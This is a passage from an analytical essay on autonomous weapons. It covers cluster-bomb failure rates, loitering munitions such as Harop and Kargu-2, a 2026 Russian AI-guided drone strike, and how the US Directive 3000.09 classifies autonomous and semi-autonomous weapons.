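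Neither case gives a reliable failure rate, because nobody has published the number of bombs dropped, and a Skeet that failed is easier to find than one that exploded. Even so, these findings are hard to reconcile with a failure rate below one percent for all Skeets.

The Skeets found at Amran may not show a breach of the American rule, though, because it counts only failures after arming. The eight still attached to their canisters had probably never armed, so perhaps only the loose one would count. That distinction matters to a villager who finds one only if an unarmed Skeet is safe to touch. King and colleagues reject that assumption for the M85, because rough handling could arm and detonate an unarmed bomblet. Skeets may be different, since they need both spin and battery power. Bomb-disposal specialists told Jenzen-Jones that unexploded Skeets were "orders of magnitude safer" than other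 submunitions. Textron's weapon may therefore have failed far more often than advertised but still left less danger behind than older cluster bombs.

The worst injuries Human Rights Watch describes came from warheads that did explode. In December 2015, the coalition attacked a military port at al-Hayma, and witnesses said the wind carried parachutes towards a fishing village 1.5 kilometres away. Explosions there wounded a woman, her four-year-old daughter and a 15-year-old boy. Doctors amputated the woman's lower right leg.

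It is unclear whether those Skeets had detected something or were self-destructing. A Skeet that self-destructs 15 metres up may be directly above a house. Jenzen-Jones asks whether the warhead still forms its armour-piercing slug when this happens, but does not answer the question. Human Rights Watch found no damaged armoured vehicles at any of the strike sites it documented. If there were no armoured vehicles in the search areas, every Skeet that worked properly should have self-destructed.

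Textron's spokesman, David Sylvestre, told Rhode Island's Future (2016) that the bombs had passed rigorous inspection and were made to attack armoured vehicles, not people. He said Textron was not responsible for misuse: "We’re not in the plane dropping the bomb." Its chief executive, Scott Donnelly, wrote that munitions that miss either destroy themselves or disarm when they hit the ground (Mills, *Protesters picket Textron in Wilmington over cluster-bomb production*). Neither statement explains why some Skeets never left their canisters.

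Saudi Arabia at first denied using cluster bombs in Yemen, according to Human Rights Watch (2015). In January 2016 its military spokesman told CNN that the coalition had used the CBU-105 once, against vehicles and "not indiscriminately".

The United States suspended transfers of the weapon to Saudi Arabia in May 2016. Stop Explosive Investments' *Last remaining U.S. producers declare having ended cluster bomb production* attributes this to concern about use in or near civilian areas, not to the failure rate. That August, Textron announced that it would stop making the weapon. Abramson and Jensen's *Textron to Halt Cluster Bomb Production* reports that the company cited fewer orders and difficulty getting sales approved in the "current political environment". AFP's *Last US cluster-bomb maker to stop production* (2016) reports that Textron still described the weapon as "smart, reliable".

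The Pentagon later abandoned its plan to retire every cluster munition that failed the one percent test, and kept its existing stocks for deterrence in Korea. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Air Force is gradually replacing its older area weapons with bombs that scatter metal fragments instead of explosive submunitions. If one of these bombs fails to explode, it leaves a single unexploded bomb rather than dozens of small warheads.

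### Four ways to end a search

All four of the following stop a weapon from attacking something later, but they leave different dangers behind.

| How the search ends | Other danger removed | Danger left |
|---|---|---|
| Self-destruction | Live explosive on the ground | An explosion where nobody chose to have one |
| Self-deactivation | Detonation by the weapon's own fuze | Explosive that people can mishandle or reuse |
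| Return to base | Explosive left in the target area | A flight home with a live warhead |
| Running out of fuel | None | A crash, possibly with a live warhead |

Self-destruction needs a working fuze, explosive and power supply at the end of the flight, while self-deactivation only needs the battery to go flat, which happens even in a badly damaged weapon. Self-deactivation is therefore a useful backup, and the cluster munitions treaty requires both. But a deactivated warhead still contains explosive, and Jenzen-Jones reports that an armed group in Syria published video instructions for reusing failed submunitions.

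Boulanin and Verbruggen found that some larger loitering weapons may be able to return to base if they find no target, though most destroy themselves. A commander who will lose an expensive weapon if it finds nothing has more reason to widen the search or program a secondary target than one who can get the weapon back.

Fuel is a poor time limit because it depends on the size of the tank, not on how long the planners' information stays accurate. The weapon may also come down anywhere, as the HARM did in Sofia, unless planners have chosen a crash area. They can do this for Harpy NG. A torpedo that runs out of power can sink, so the San Remo rule is much easier to meet at sea than a similar rule would be on land.

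Planners can set a time limit much shorter than the fuel supply allows. Current US policy requires an autonomous weapon to end an engagement or get operator input if it cannot finish within the intended time and area.

### Why mines met stricter rules

A mine uses no fuel while it waits, so it can remain dangerous for months or years unless someone clears it or its fuze fails. Hague VIII requires a drifting contact mine to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it. An anchored mine may wait indefinitely, but must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose.

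The difference makes sense because ships can avoid an anchored minefield if they know where it is, but nobody can predict where a drifting mine will go. The San Remo Manual keeps this principle and requires mines to neutralise themselves once they come loose or the navy otherwise loses control of them.

A fixed position protects people less on land, where they have to use the same roads and fields during a war and return to them afterwards. The simplest anti-personnel mine also has about the crudest target profile, since anyone who steps on it can set it off. If ten people use a path each day, someone could step on a mine there 900 times in 90 days, whereas a Skeet scanning the path for eight seconds would usually detect nobody.

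States responded with much stricter rules. A 1996 protocol requires at least 90 percent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. The mines must also have a backup self-deactivation feature, so that no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days. The 1997 Ottawa Convention banned anti-personnel mines altogether, although several of Russia's neighbours have recently withdrawn from it. The cluster munitions treaty "does not apply to mines" and leaves them to these other agreements.

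An unexploded submunition can blur that distinction. Human Rights Watch calls such remnants "de facto landmines" because a warhead designed to be dangerous for a few seconds can lie in a field and explode when somebody picks it up.

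## The operator's power to abort, and attacks made without it

Self-destruct timers and search boundaries deal only with dangers that planners foresaw before launch. Someone watching live video can also stop an attack if a bus pulls up beside the target. Harpy has no camera, so nobody can do this with Harpy. According to Bode and Watts, IAI began developing Harop, which has a camera and a two-way data link, in the late 1990s and first showed it in 2009.

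The camera and link added a human check to each attack and also widened the range of targets. Harpy can attack only radars that transmit, whereas IAI's *HAROP* (2025), a sales brochure, lists tanks, command posts, supply depots and unmanned boats. An operator can recognise these on a screen even if they transmit nothing.

### A Harop attack from launch to impact

IAI's own description, which Bode and Watts quote, gives the following sequence:

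1. Before launch, the crew programs each Harop to fly to a holding area, where it circles. It can stay in the air for nine hours.
2. The operator picks one of the circling munitions and directs it to the area where a target may be.
3. Harop's camera sends back video in visible light or infrared. The operator selects a target in the picture and orders the attack.
4. Harop tracks the selected object, dives at it and explodes on impact.
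5. If the operator calls off the dive, the same munition can attack again later.

IAI told The Jerusalem Post (*IAI exhibits upgraded HAROP suicide drone for clients*) that in customer demonstrations, its HAROP munition circled for several hours before anyone selected a target. An operator can use that time to watch a building or vehicle before approving an attack on it.

A weapon that needs approval to attack shouldn't do so if it loses contact with its operator before getting it. If it loses contact during the dive, the operator can no longer abort and the attack goes ahead. A weapon that attacked unless its operator objected would be much less safe, because an enemy jammer could block the objection.

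### What an operator can judge during the dive

The War Zone's *The sound of this nighttime suicide drone strike is absolutely terrifying* describes a video from Nagorno-Karabakh in which a Harop ends its dive at over 250 miles per hour. At that speed, about 110 metres a second, it covers the last kilometre in nine seconds. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that operators of such weapons can abort until a few seconds before impact.

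Suppose the operator can abort until three seconds before impact, when Harop is about 335 metres from the target. If it takes two seconds in total for the video to arrive, the operator to notice a problem and react, and the command to reach Harop, the problem must be in the camera's view at least five seconds before impact. An abort would come too late for someone who steps out of a doorway after that. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 70 metres in those five seconds.

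Unless the camera can zoom out, the view also narrows as the munition gets closer, so the operator sees the target in more detail but less of the street around it. A camera with a ten-degree field of view covers a width of about 175 metres from a kilometre away, but only about 50 metres from 300 metres away.

In those seconds, an operator can check that the munition is still following the right object and that nobody has walked into view. The operator doesn't have time to find out who is inside a building or to weigh the target's military value against the likely harm to civilians. The operator has to settle those questions before approving the attack, and often needs information that a camera can't provide.

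Boulanin and Verbruggen report that Azerbaijan used Harop against six Armenian targets in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016, and they describe all six as military. One was a bus full of volunteers. The operators reportedly used the human-controlled mode. Aerial video could show them a bus but little about who was in it, so if they knew about the volunteers, they probably knew from another source.

Bode and Watts doubt that operators always examine targets properly. Many of the smaller munitions have short ranges, so their operators work close to the fighting and under pressure. Some may also have had little training. Ukrainian operators of the Phoenix Ghost, an American loitering munition, appear to have had a one-week course. People working under these conditions may accept whatever the software suggests, which is known as automation bias. Bode and Watts base this concern largely on research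 into air-defence systems, including the Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. They do not measure how often operators of loitering munitions approve a wrong target.

An operator may also make some of the same mistakes as the software. In Jacques's calculations, a second munition often repeated the first one's error because both were prone to misidentify the same objects. If the software mistakes a blurred infrared image of a lorry for a tank, a tired soldier may too. An independent source, such as a scout who can see the lorry, would be a better check than a second look at the same image.

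### Why LOCAAS and similar weapons never entered service

Other armed forces tried to build loitering weapons that would find vehicles without an operator. Boulanin and Verbruggen name four programmes that never got past research and development:

- LOCAAS, the US Air Force's Low Cost Autonomous Attack System
- NLOS-LS, the US Army's Non-Line-of-Sight Launch System
- Taifun, or TARES, in Germany
- BLADE (Battlefield Loitering Artillery Direct Effect) in Britain

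They mention technical problems and cost, but say controversy over autonomous targeting was a key reason for the cancellations. The only evidence they cite for this is one page about the US Air Force in a study by Barry Watts for CSBA, a Washington defence think tank.

LOCAAS was a small missile with a jet engine and a laser radar, which measures an object's shape in three dimensions. According to FAS's *Smart Weapons*, it could fly for up to 30 minutes and set off its warhead in one of three ways, depending on how hard the target was. The Air Force had a strong reason to want it after the 1991 Gulf War, when aircrews claimed to have destroyed about 100 Iraqi Scud launchers but researchers could not confirm even one, according to CSBA. The launchers came out of hiding, fired and disappeared. Many LOCAAS missiles spread over the area might have caught them.

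The early tests went well. Warwick, an aviation journalist, reported that in the last flight of an unpowered version, the missile picked out a Scud launcher from an array of tanks. It carried no warhead, but the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, said it would have scored a direct hit. CSBA called the work on target recognition "surprisingly successful". The company later reported five successful flights. There is no sign in these tests of a technical failure that would have ended the programme, but five flights, like the Norwegian missile's six firings, are far too few to show that the weapon was safe to use near civilians.

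The best evidence of unease is that the Air Force, after work on the powered version of LOCAAS began in 1998, insisted on a data link so that a person could stay in control. CSBA attributes this to an unsettling contrast with laser-guided bombs, which usually fall for less than 30 seconds and whose attack an operator can abort at any point by switching off the laser. Air & Space Forces Magazine described a successful test of LOCAAS with an operator in the loop, in which the missile flew more than 40 nautical miles in 15 minutes and reported the targets it found.

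The link makes it harder to argue that unease ended LOCAAS, because the Air Force by then had a version that a person could control. Unease may still have contributed indirectly. CSBA points out that the original design was attractive partly because it did not need a high-capacity link, which an enemy could jam. By requiring a link, the Air Force gave up part of the reason for buying the missile.

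Cost is a serious rival explanation. The target price was $33,000 per missile in 1998 dollars. By late 2005, Lockheed's programme manager estimated $75,000 per missile for an order of 50,000, or $3.75 billion in total. CSBA argues that even $100,000 would have been a bargain compared with a cruise missile, and concludes that the main barrier was cultural. But the missile could have been a bargain by that comparison and still not have fit into the budget.

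Watts was also writing before the programme ended, which was in 2007 according to Boulanin and Verbruggen. He saw signs that the Air Force would "let LOCAAS die" and inferred the motive, but he quoted no officer or document that stated it.

The evidence for the other three is weaker. One of the missiles in the Army's NLOS-LS container, the Loitering Attack Missile, was essentially a version of LOCAAS. When the Army dropped it, CSBA took the decision as further evidence of cultural resistance to autonomous weapons, but quoted nothing from the Army to support this and accepted that cost may have contributed. The Army's own budget papers recorded concern about the missile's cost. For Taifun and BLADE, Boulanin and Verbruggen cite nothing that links the cancellation to autonomy, and they suggest that diplomats find out more about the debates surrounding such programmes. Unease did change the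 design of LOCAAS and may have helped to end it, but nobody has shown that it ended the other three.

### Munitions that might be able to attack without approval

In *Loitering munitions*, Bode and Watts (2023) examined 24 models and found 14 with anti-personnel target profiles and 18 that manufacturers advertise for use in populated areas. The flight endurance of the anti-personnel models ranges from 15 minutes to six hours.

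In their longer study, Bode and Watts explain that the 14 weapons can carry a fragmentation warhead designed to hit people. This means the weapons can kill people, but it doesn't show that their software can recognise a person. If an operator picks every target, the weapon needs no stored profile of a human being.

Software that attacked people on its own would face a harder problem than software that attacked tanks. Almost any tank in a war zone is a military object, but a human shape might be a soldier, a farmer or a medic. Even a correctly identified soldier may be wounded or trying to surrender, and the law protects both. An operator with a clear picture can sometimes recognize these cases.

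Manufacturers argue that small, precise munitions reduce civilian casualties in cities. That is plausible when the alternative is artillery and an operator is watching. If no operator is watching, a city is about the worst place to use such a weapon because it contains so many false targets.

Bode and Watts argue that many current models have a "latent" ability to select and attack targets without approval, and that armed forces may come to use it under pressure. Manufacturers or other sources describe at least eight of the 24 models as having some form of target-recognition software. The chief executive of AeroVironment, which makes the American Switchblade munitions, said the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today".

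The manufacturers reply that a person approves each strike. Travis Reddy, chief executive of the Australian company DefendTex, said its Drone40 "will never be autonomous" and will not attack without human confirmation. IAI's 2025 brochure describes Harop as under human supervision. Bode and Watts accept that armed forces do not appear to be using most of these munitions autonomously, but think current practice is already lowering the standard of human control.

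It is hard to tell from brochures whether a weapon can pick its own targets. A company may exaggerate autonomy to attract buyers or play it down to avoid criticism. Recognition software may also be there only to help an operator notice vehicles by drawing boxes around them. The weapon can pick its own targets only if someone connects the software's output to the command to attack. This might take only a software change on some models, but designers may have made it much harder on others, and a buyer would need to inspect the code to know.

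### When jamming cuts the link

All this human control depends on a radio signal. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Future Force* lists distance, terrain, weather and enemy jamming among the things that can interrupt it. Without a satellite link, radio control is practical to about 110 miles. Even without jamming, a diving munition may drop too low for the signal to reach it. A drone that has to avoid detection may need to keep its transmitter off.

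IAI advertises Harop as immune to jamming of satellite navigation. But the video travels over a different signal, so the munition can lose contact with its operator even when its navigation works.

Designers can respond by letting the munition **finish an attack on a target that a person has picked**. Suppose an operator marks a tank from a kilometre away and a jammer cuts the video at 500 metres. Onboard software keeps tracking the tank and steers the munition towards it. The operator chose the target, but nobody can now abort the attack.

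Several munitions advertised as autonomous attack a target that has been selected for them. The Polish manufacturer WB Group offers a "fully autonomous attack mode" on its Warmate munition, but for a selected target. The Israeli company Elbit Systems calls its SkyStriker fully autonomous and says in the same sentence that it strikes "operator-designated targets". Both descriptions appear in Bode and Watts.

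The other response is to let the munition pick its own target if it loses contact before the operator has marked one. It then searches an area for a type of object, as Harpy does for radars. It could instead fly home, crash in an empty place or keep circling until the link returns, but any of these may waste it. A commander who loses most munitions to jamming therefore has a strong incentive to try letting them pick their own targets.

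A munition sent to attack a target chosen by a person can end up choosing a different one. If the marked tank drives behind some trees, the software may lose track of it. At 36 kilometres an hour, the tank can be up to 100 metres away after ten seconds, and another tank may be nearer to the predicted position. If the munition accepts whatever tank it detects next, it has chosen a new target. Designers can prevent this by making the munition abort the attack once it has lost the marked tank for more than a second or two, but this will also stop some attacks that would have hit the right tank.

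Jamming is a much better argument for letting a weapon finish an attack after it loses contact with its operator than for letting it choose the target. Jamming often blocks the signal only for the last part of the flight, when a person has already had time to choose. It supports letting the weapon choose only where the enemy can jam the whole search area.

Ukrainian officials discussed going further in January 2023. Bode and Watts quote Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister for digital transformation, who called loitering munitions without a human in the loop "a logical and inevitable next step". Lieutenant Colonel Yaroslav Honchar said Ukraine had not yet crossed that line. He also gave a reason other than jamming for crossing it, the need to make decisions at machine speed.

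### Recognising an image and recognising a radar signal

A munition that has lost contact with its operator needs a way to recognise a target. Harpy compares a radar's transmission with values that engineers wrote in a file, and anyone with access to the file can read them.

With learned image recognition, by contrast, developers collect many pictures and people label the objects in them. A training program then adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs match the labels. Given a new picture, the network produces a score for each object it detects, such as 0.93 for "tank", and the munition treats the object as a target if the score is above a threshold. Nobody wrote a description of a tank for the network to use, so the developers can't simply read its criteria and have to test it on other pictures to find out how it behaves.

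A network's results depend heavily on whether its training pictures resemble the battlefield. A network trained on summer scenes may do badly in snow. If it has learned to associate tanks with muddy tracks, it may overestimate the likelihood that a tractor on a muddy track is a tank. The academics Elke Schwarz and Jessica Dorsey argue in Asia Times that data from armed conflicts is hard to obtain and almost always insufficient for such varied conditions.

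A target is also easier to misidentify from an image than from a missile-guidance radar's signal, because everything in front of a camera produces an image, including wrecks, decoys and farm machinery. As with radars, a correct match may not show who owns the target. The Drone40 can reportedly recognise the radar profile of a T-72 tank, which both Russia and Ukraine use.

In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen described machine learning in weapons as experimental because of basic problems with predictability. Bode and Watts found references to AI for only two of the 24 munitions they studied, Russia's Lancet-3 and Turkey's Kargu-2. They recommend banning machine learning from the targeting functions of loitering munitions.

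Measured error rates would show how serious these problems are, but hardly any are available. STM, which makes the Kargu-2, says the drone has an automatic target recognition system, but Bode and Watts found no published technical specification for it. A promotional video from 2018 appears to show the drone identifying a parked pickup truck and then striking it, but one success in an advertisement is almost no evidence of how often the software would mistake a different truck for its target.

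An error rate per picture would also be easy to misread. Suppose a network wrongly detects a tank in one picture in 10,000. During a ten-minute flight, a camera that takes 20 pictures a second supplies 12,000. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false detection would be about 70 percent. In practice, successive pictures are very similar, so errors come in clusters, and designers can require a detection to persist for several pictures. That filters out brief errors, but not repeated false detections of a tractor that looks like a tank from every angle. The useful figure is the rate of wrong attacks per flight over a particular kind of landscape.

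### Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2, a seven-kilogram quadcopter that can fly for 30 minutes, became famous because of one paragraph in a UN report of more than 500 pages. In that paragraph, a panel of experts described in 2021 how forces allied with Libya's government had attacked the retreating troops of a rival commander, Khalifa Haftar, in March 2020. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* quotes the paragraph in full.

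The panel said that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems" had then hunted down the troops and attacked them remotely. It named the Kargu-2 as an example of these autonomous systems and also mentioned other loitering munitions. It said the autonomous weapons could attack without a data connection to an operator, and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

The panel's wording does not establish that an autonomous weapon hunted people, although many news outlets reported this as the first time one had. The "or" leaves open which weapons made the attacks. "Capability" describes what Kargu-2 could do, and the panel does not state which mode it was in. Bode and Watts add that the panel mentions significant casualties in the battle without saying outright that Kargu-2 caused any.

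STM denied that its drone had attacked autonomously. Its chief executive, Hakan Güleryüz, said the drone could not select a target and attack "unless an operator pushes the button". But the company had earlier advertised "both autonomous and manual modes" and deep-learning algorithms. After the UN report, the company's brochures described only the drone's navigation as autonomous. Bode and Watts think STM probably changed the wording rather than the drone.

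STM's older advertising doesn't prove that Kargu-2 could choose its own targets, either. In its 2018 video, STM promised that an operator could "autonomously fire-and-forget through entry of the target coordinates". If a person types in the coordinates of a particular truck, that person has chosen the target, and the drone needs no data link to fly there. An attack of this kind would fit the panel's remark about connectivity, but it would fit the word "find" less well.

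To settle the question, investigators would need the drone's settings, a flight log, or testimony from the people who launched it. The panel published none of these in the disputed paragraph. Kargu-2 may have picked its own targets in Libya, but the public evidence does not establish that it did. STM's denial does not rule it out either, because a manufacturer may not know how a customer used its product.

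### The V2U and the strike in Zaporizhzhia

Similarly, neither Just Security nor CSIS establishes that a Russian V2U chose its own target in any particular attack. CSIS's doubt that anyone has fielded a fully autonomous drone applies to Ukraine as well.

Investigators know more about another Russian drone, a Molniya that exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. It killed Tetiana Bubynets (19), Oleksiy Svirin (41) and Roman Karpiy (48). The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) attributes the account to Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and specialists who examined the wreckage.

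The wreckage contained a Jetson Orin, a small computer from the American company Nvidia. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, notes that Nvidia does not sell it in Russia but resellers do. The object-recognition code was unencrypted and still readable, according to Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*. An Israeli report in Hebrew, Walla's *שליחות AI קטלנית* (2026), adds that the developers had trained the computer to recognise gas tanks and to navigate by images of the terrain. A drone that navigates this way needs neither a satellite signal nor an operator, so jamming would not stop it.

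This is much better evidence than exists for Kargu-2, because the specialists could examine the software itself. The code can show what kinds of object the drone was able to recognise, but not what it detected on its last flight, unless the computer also kept a record. The many articles about the strike draw on a single New York Times investigation, published on 24 August, so they count as one account. Most of the kinds of source that the investigation names are on one side of the war.

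The drone apparently flew and selected its target without an operator, and headlines, including that of Meduza's *NYT* (2026), called it fully autonomous. But Schwarz and Dorsey explain in Asia Times that its programmers sent it to the petrol station, where the software chose the precise target, probably propane tanks. That delegates less than sending a drone to look for gas tanks anywhere in the city. It resembles an attack on a located group of battle tanks, in which each seeker selects one.

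According to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026), the drone hit a wall and exploded before it reached its target, scattering fragments around the area, so mistaken recognition does not seem to have caused the deaths. If it had found the propane tanks, the software would have worked as intended, and the explosion might have killed more people. With a video link, an operator could have seen people at the petrol station and called off the attack. But whoever sent the drone there had already chosen a place where civilians were likely to be, and the power to abort protects civilians only if the operator is willing to use it.

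## The US rule that separates semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons

Since November 2012, the United States has had a written rule that separates attacks on targets selected by a person from attacks on targets selected by the weapon. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, signed the first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which officials usually call Directive 3000.09. The department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced it in January 2023 under the same number.

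In both versions, a weapon is autonomous if it "can select and engage targets" without further input from an operator after somebody activates it. A weapon that can do this is autonomous even if somebody is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it "can" do and a semi-autonomous weapon by what it is "intended" to do, so one missile can meet both definitions. For example, a missile that locks on after launch can hit a truck nobody picked, even if its crew intends it to hit the lead truck of a convoy. The directive deals with this overlap in a clause about the seeker's acquisition basket.

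### The basket clause

Under this clause, a fire-and-forget or lock-on-after-launch munition counts as semi-autonomous if its crew relies on tactics to "maximize the probability" that, when the seeker switches on, the basket holds only the individual targets or groups that an operator selected. The tactics might include limiting how old the target's reported position may be, specifying a direction to fire from, and setting the point at which the seeker should start searching. The 2023 text repeats the 2012 wording almost exactly.

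The same missile can therefore count as either a semi-autonomous or an autonomous weapon. It is semi-autonomous if fired at a convoy the crew has just located, but autonomous if the crew fires it into the next valley in case there are trucks there.

The clause sets no minimum probability. Suppose a convoy moves at 20 kilometres an hour, and the surrounding area has one other military vehicle per 100 square kilometres, scattered at random. The basket has to cover everywhere the convoy could have gone since the last report. The chance that it contains no other military vehicle is about 92 percent after five minutes and 46 percent after 15. A crew with no faster way to attack could argue that it had maximised the probability in both cases, even though after 15 minutes the basket is more likely than not to contain a vehicle the crew did not select.

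The clause is also unclear because the directive does not define "targets". If the word means military objects, a bus behind the convoy doesn't count, so the crew can satisfy the clause with the bus well inside the basket. A second enemy convoy on the same road would count, even though hitting it might harm no civilians. If "targets" means anything the seeker would accept, the bus counts too. This second reading protects civilians better, but the crew must obey the law of war on either reading, which gives the bus some protection.

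Finally, the clause applies only to the moment when the seeker switches on. That works for a missile that searches for a few seconds before impact, but poorly for a loitering munition, whose seeker may switch on over an empty valley and keep searching for hours while vehicles drive in. An empty basket contains no unselected targets, but the munition still isn't semi-autonomous, because the general definition also applies and nobody has selected a target for it.

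### Why a model of tank is not a group

The 2012 directive used the term "specific target group" without defining it. A commander could have argued that all the T-72 tanks in a valley formed such a group, and that a missile sent to find one was therefore semi-autonomous. The 2023 version rules this out. It defines the term as a discrete group of potential targets, such as a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships, and excludes a general class or a specific type of target.

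The distinction makes sense because somebody has to find a formation before selecting it. The operator then knows roughly where the tanks are, and can consider what is near them and whether they are worth attacking. An operator who specifies only a model of tank has written a target profile and left the seeker to find something that fits it. That could be a tank nobody has found, one that now belongs to another side, or one on display outside a museum.

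The definition leaves unclear how large or spread out a group may be. Just Security criticizes this gap and asks the Pentagon to work through the borderline cases. In the 1980s Tomahawk simulation, the size of the group makes a large difference to the success rate. Of the 78 missiles that hit a ship, 17 hit the intended one, a success rate of 22 percent if the operator had selected a single ship. If the operator had selected the whole enemy flotilla, and all the enemy ships hit belonged to it, the same hits would give a success rate of 90 percent.

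### Three attacks under the rule

**A radar-hunting weapon released over an area**, such as Harpy, is autonomous when its operators do not know which radar will transmit. They have chosen a type of signal and a place to wait for it. The directive exempts some forms of electronic attack from senior approval, but only those that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming. Harpy explodes, so it is not exempt, even though the 2012 glossary lists anti-radiation weapons under "electronic attack".

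A HARM fired at a radar that is already transmitting would normally be semi-autonomous, since the pilot has selected the radar. The label describes how the crew means to use the missile and doesn't guarantee that it will hit that radar. In the most common account of the 1991 accident, the crew had chosen a real enemy radar, but the seeker switched to the B-52, which was also within the area where the seeker could lock on to a target.

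A missile fired at a located convoy of four trucks is semi-autonomous even if the seeker chooses which truck to hit, because an operator selected the trucks as a discrete group. The crew still needs tactics that keep other targets out of the seeker's acquisition basket, the area it searches. It could fire soon after the scout's report, route the missile along an empty stretch of road and have the seeker switch on late. If the report is an hour old and the crew widens the search to the whole district, the crew can hardly claim that the basket will contain only the convoy.

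**A tank formation that scatters before the weapons arrive** is the hardest of these cases. The attack was semi-autonomous when the commander ordered it, because the tanks were together and a reconnaissance aircraft had found them. But the basket clause applies when the seeker switches on, and by then the tanks are spread among whatever else is in the district. If a drone cannot tell them from other tanks of the same model, it is searching for a type of tank, so the commander's selection of those particular tanks may not keep the attack semi-autonomous for the whole flight.

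The commander can avoid this by setting the limits more carefully. For example, the drones could abort unless their sensors detect at least four tanks within 500 metres of each other. They would then not attack a group that had broken up, even if nobody noticed the change in time, but some would also turn back from tanks that were lawful targets.

The US classification doesn't show whether an attack is lawful. Whoever sent the Russian drone to the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia may have selected the station's propane tanks as a group. If so, the attack was semi-autonomous under the US definitions, but it was just as dangerous to the people buying petrol.

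### What follows from the label

The United States does not ban autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told Breaking Defense when the 2023 version came out that the policy "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Classifying a weapon as autonomous mainly adds a layer of approval. Three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before the armed forces field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

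Before development, the officials check that the design lets commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", that it accounts for risks to non-targets, and that there is a plan for realistic testing. Before fielding, they check the test results, the training and whether engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages. "Appropriate levels" has no definition, and according to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right amount of judgement depends on the weapon and where it is used.

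Formal development starts late in a programme, after a preliminary design review, and "fielding" excludes tests and experiments. A company can therefore build and fly a prototype that chooses its own targets before anyone senior has approved it.

The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from senior approval:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously.
- Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships, vehicles or aircraft with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, such as a ship's gun that shoots down missiles while the crew watches. They may select only equipment as targets.
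- Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against equipment.
- Weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels dates from 2023. It is looser than the older exemption for crewed platforms because it does not require the attack to be sudden or massed, or the defence to be local. Under it, an uncrewed boat could patrol close to an enemy coast with a gun that selects approaching boats as targets, provided an operator can intervene.

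Other differences between the two versions are easier to see side by side.

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Specific target group | No definition | A discrete group, not a type |
| Limits on an engagement | Intended time | Intended time, area and other constraints |
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not select new targets | No separate rule |
| People as targets of exempt defensive weapons | Not allowed | Not allowed, since only equipment qualifies |
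| Military officer in the senior review | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Vice chairman |
| New review of a changed weapon | No explicit rule | Required if the changes are substantial |

The missing rule on lost communications probably matters less than it seems, even though jamming often cuts the link to a drone. In 2012, a weapon had to meet the rule to avoid senior approval. Under the 2023 text, a drone designed to pick its own target when the link fails has an autonomous mode, so it needs senior approval anyway. But engineers no longer have a plain statement of what a semi-autonomous drone must not do when it loses contact.

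In urgent cases the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review. The 2012 text excluded the legal review from this waiver. The 2023 waiver paragraph omits that exclusion, but a separate paragraph still makes each service responsible for legal reviews of the weapons it buys or modifies.

Outsiders cannot check how these approvals work in practice. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. The directive requires approval for offensive fully autonomous weapons, and the public does not know whether officials have given it. Just Security reads the directive as meaning that the United States does not currently authorise these weapons, which is a stronger claim than the text supports.

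### When a changed weapon needs a new review

An existing approval does not cover a new version of an autonomous weapon whose algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. Suppose officials approve a radar-hunting weapon for use against missile batteries in a desert. Adding ships' radars to its library would change both its targets and its operating environment, since coastal waters are full of civilian radars. The new version would very likely need another review, even if the manufacturer called it a software update.

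The same list applies when only the enemy's tactics have changed. If the other side starts placing imitation transmitters beside hospitals, the countermeasures have changed, even though the weapon's hardware and software may be the same as when officials approved it. The text calls for the new review when a weapon is modified, so this change alone might not trigger one. It should at least trigger new tests, because the services must monitor the operating environment and identify when more testing is necessary.

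Learned image recognition makes "substantially" hard to apply. Developers may retrain a network every week, and each new version is a slightly different algorithm. The directive also requires that engineers be able to reprogram these weapons rapidly, which would be pointless if three senior officials had to review every change. The test is whether the new version differs substantially from the one officials approved, not from last week's. Fifty small updates could add up to a substantial change, but nobody would notice unless they kept comparing new versions with the approved one. The directive doesn't define how large a difference is substantial, for example by setting a permitted change in the error rate.

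### Limits that apply to both kinds of weapon

A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from the senior review but not from the rest of the directive. Semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons must both undergo realistic tests and finish an engagement within a time and an area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get more operator input before continuing.

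Before the 2023 text added an area limit, a drone that had 20 minutes to attack a tank could have followed it out of the valley and into a town without exceeding the time limit. The new text also covers "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", so a commander could, for example, allow the weapon to attack only in clear weather.

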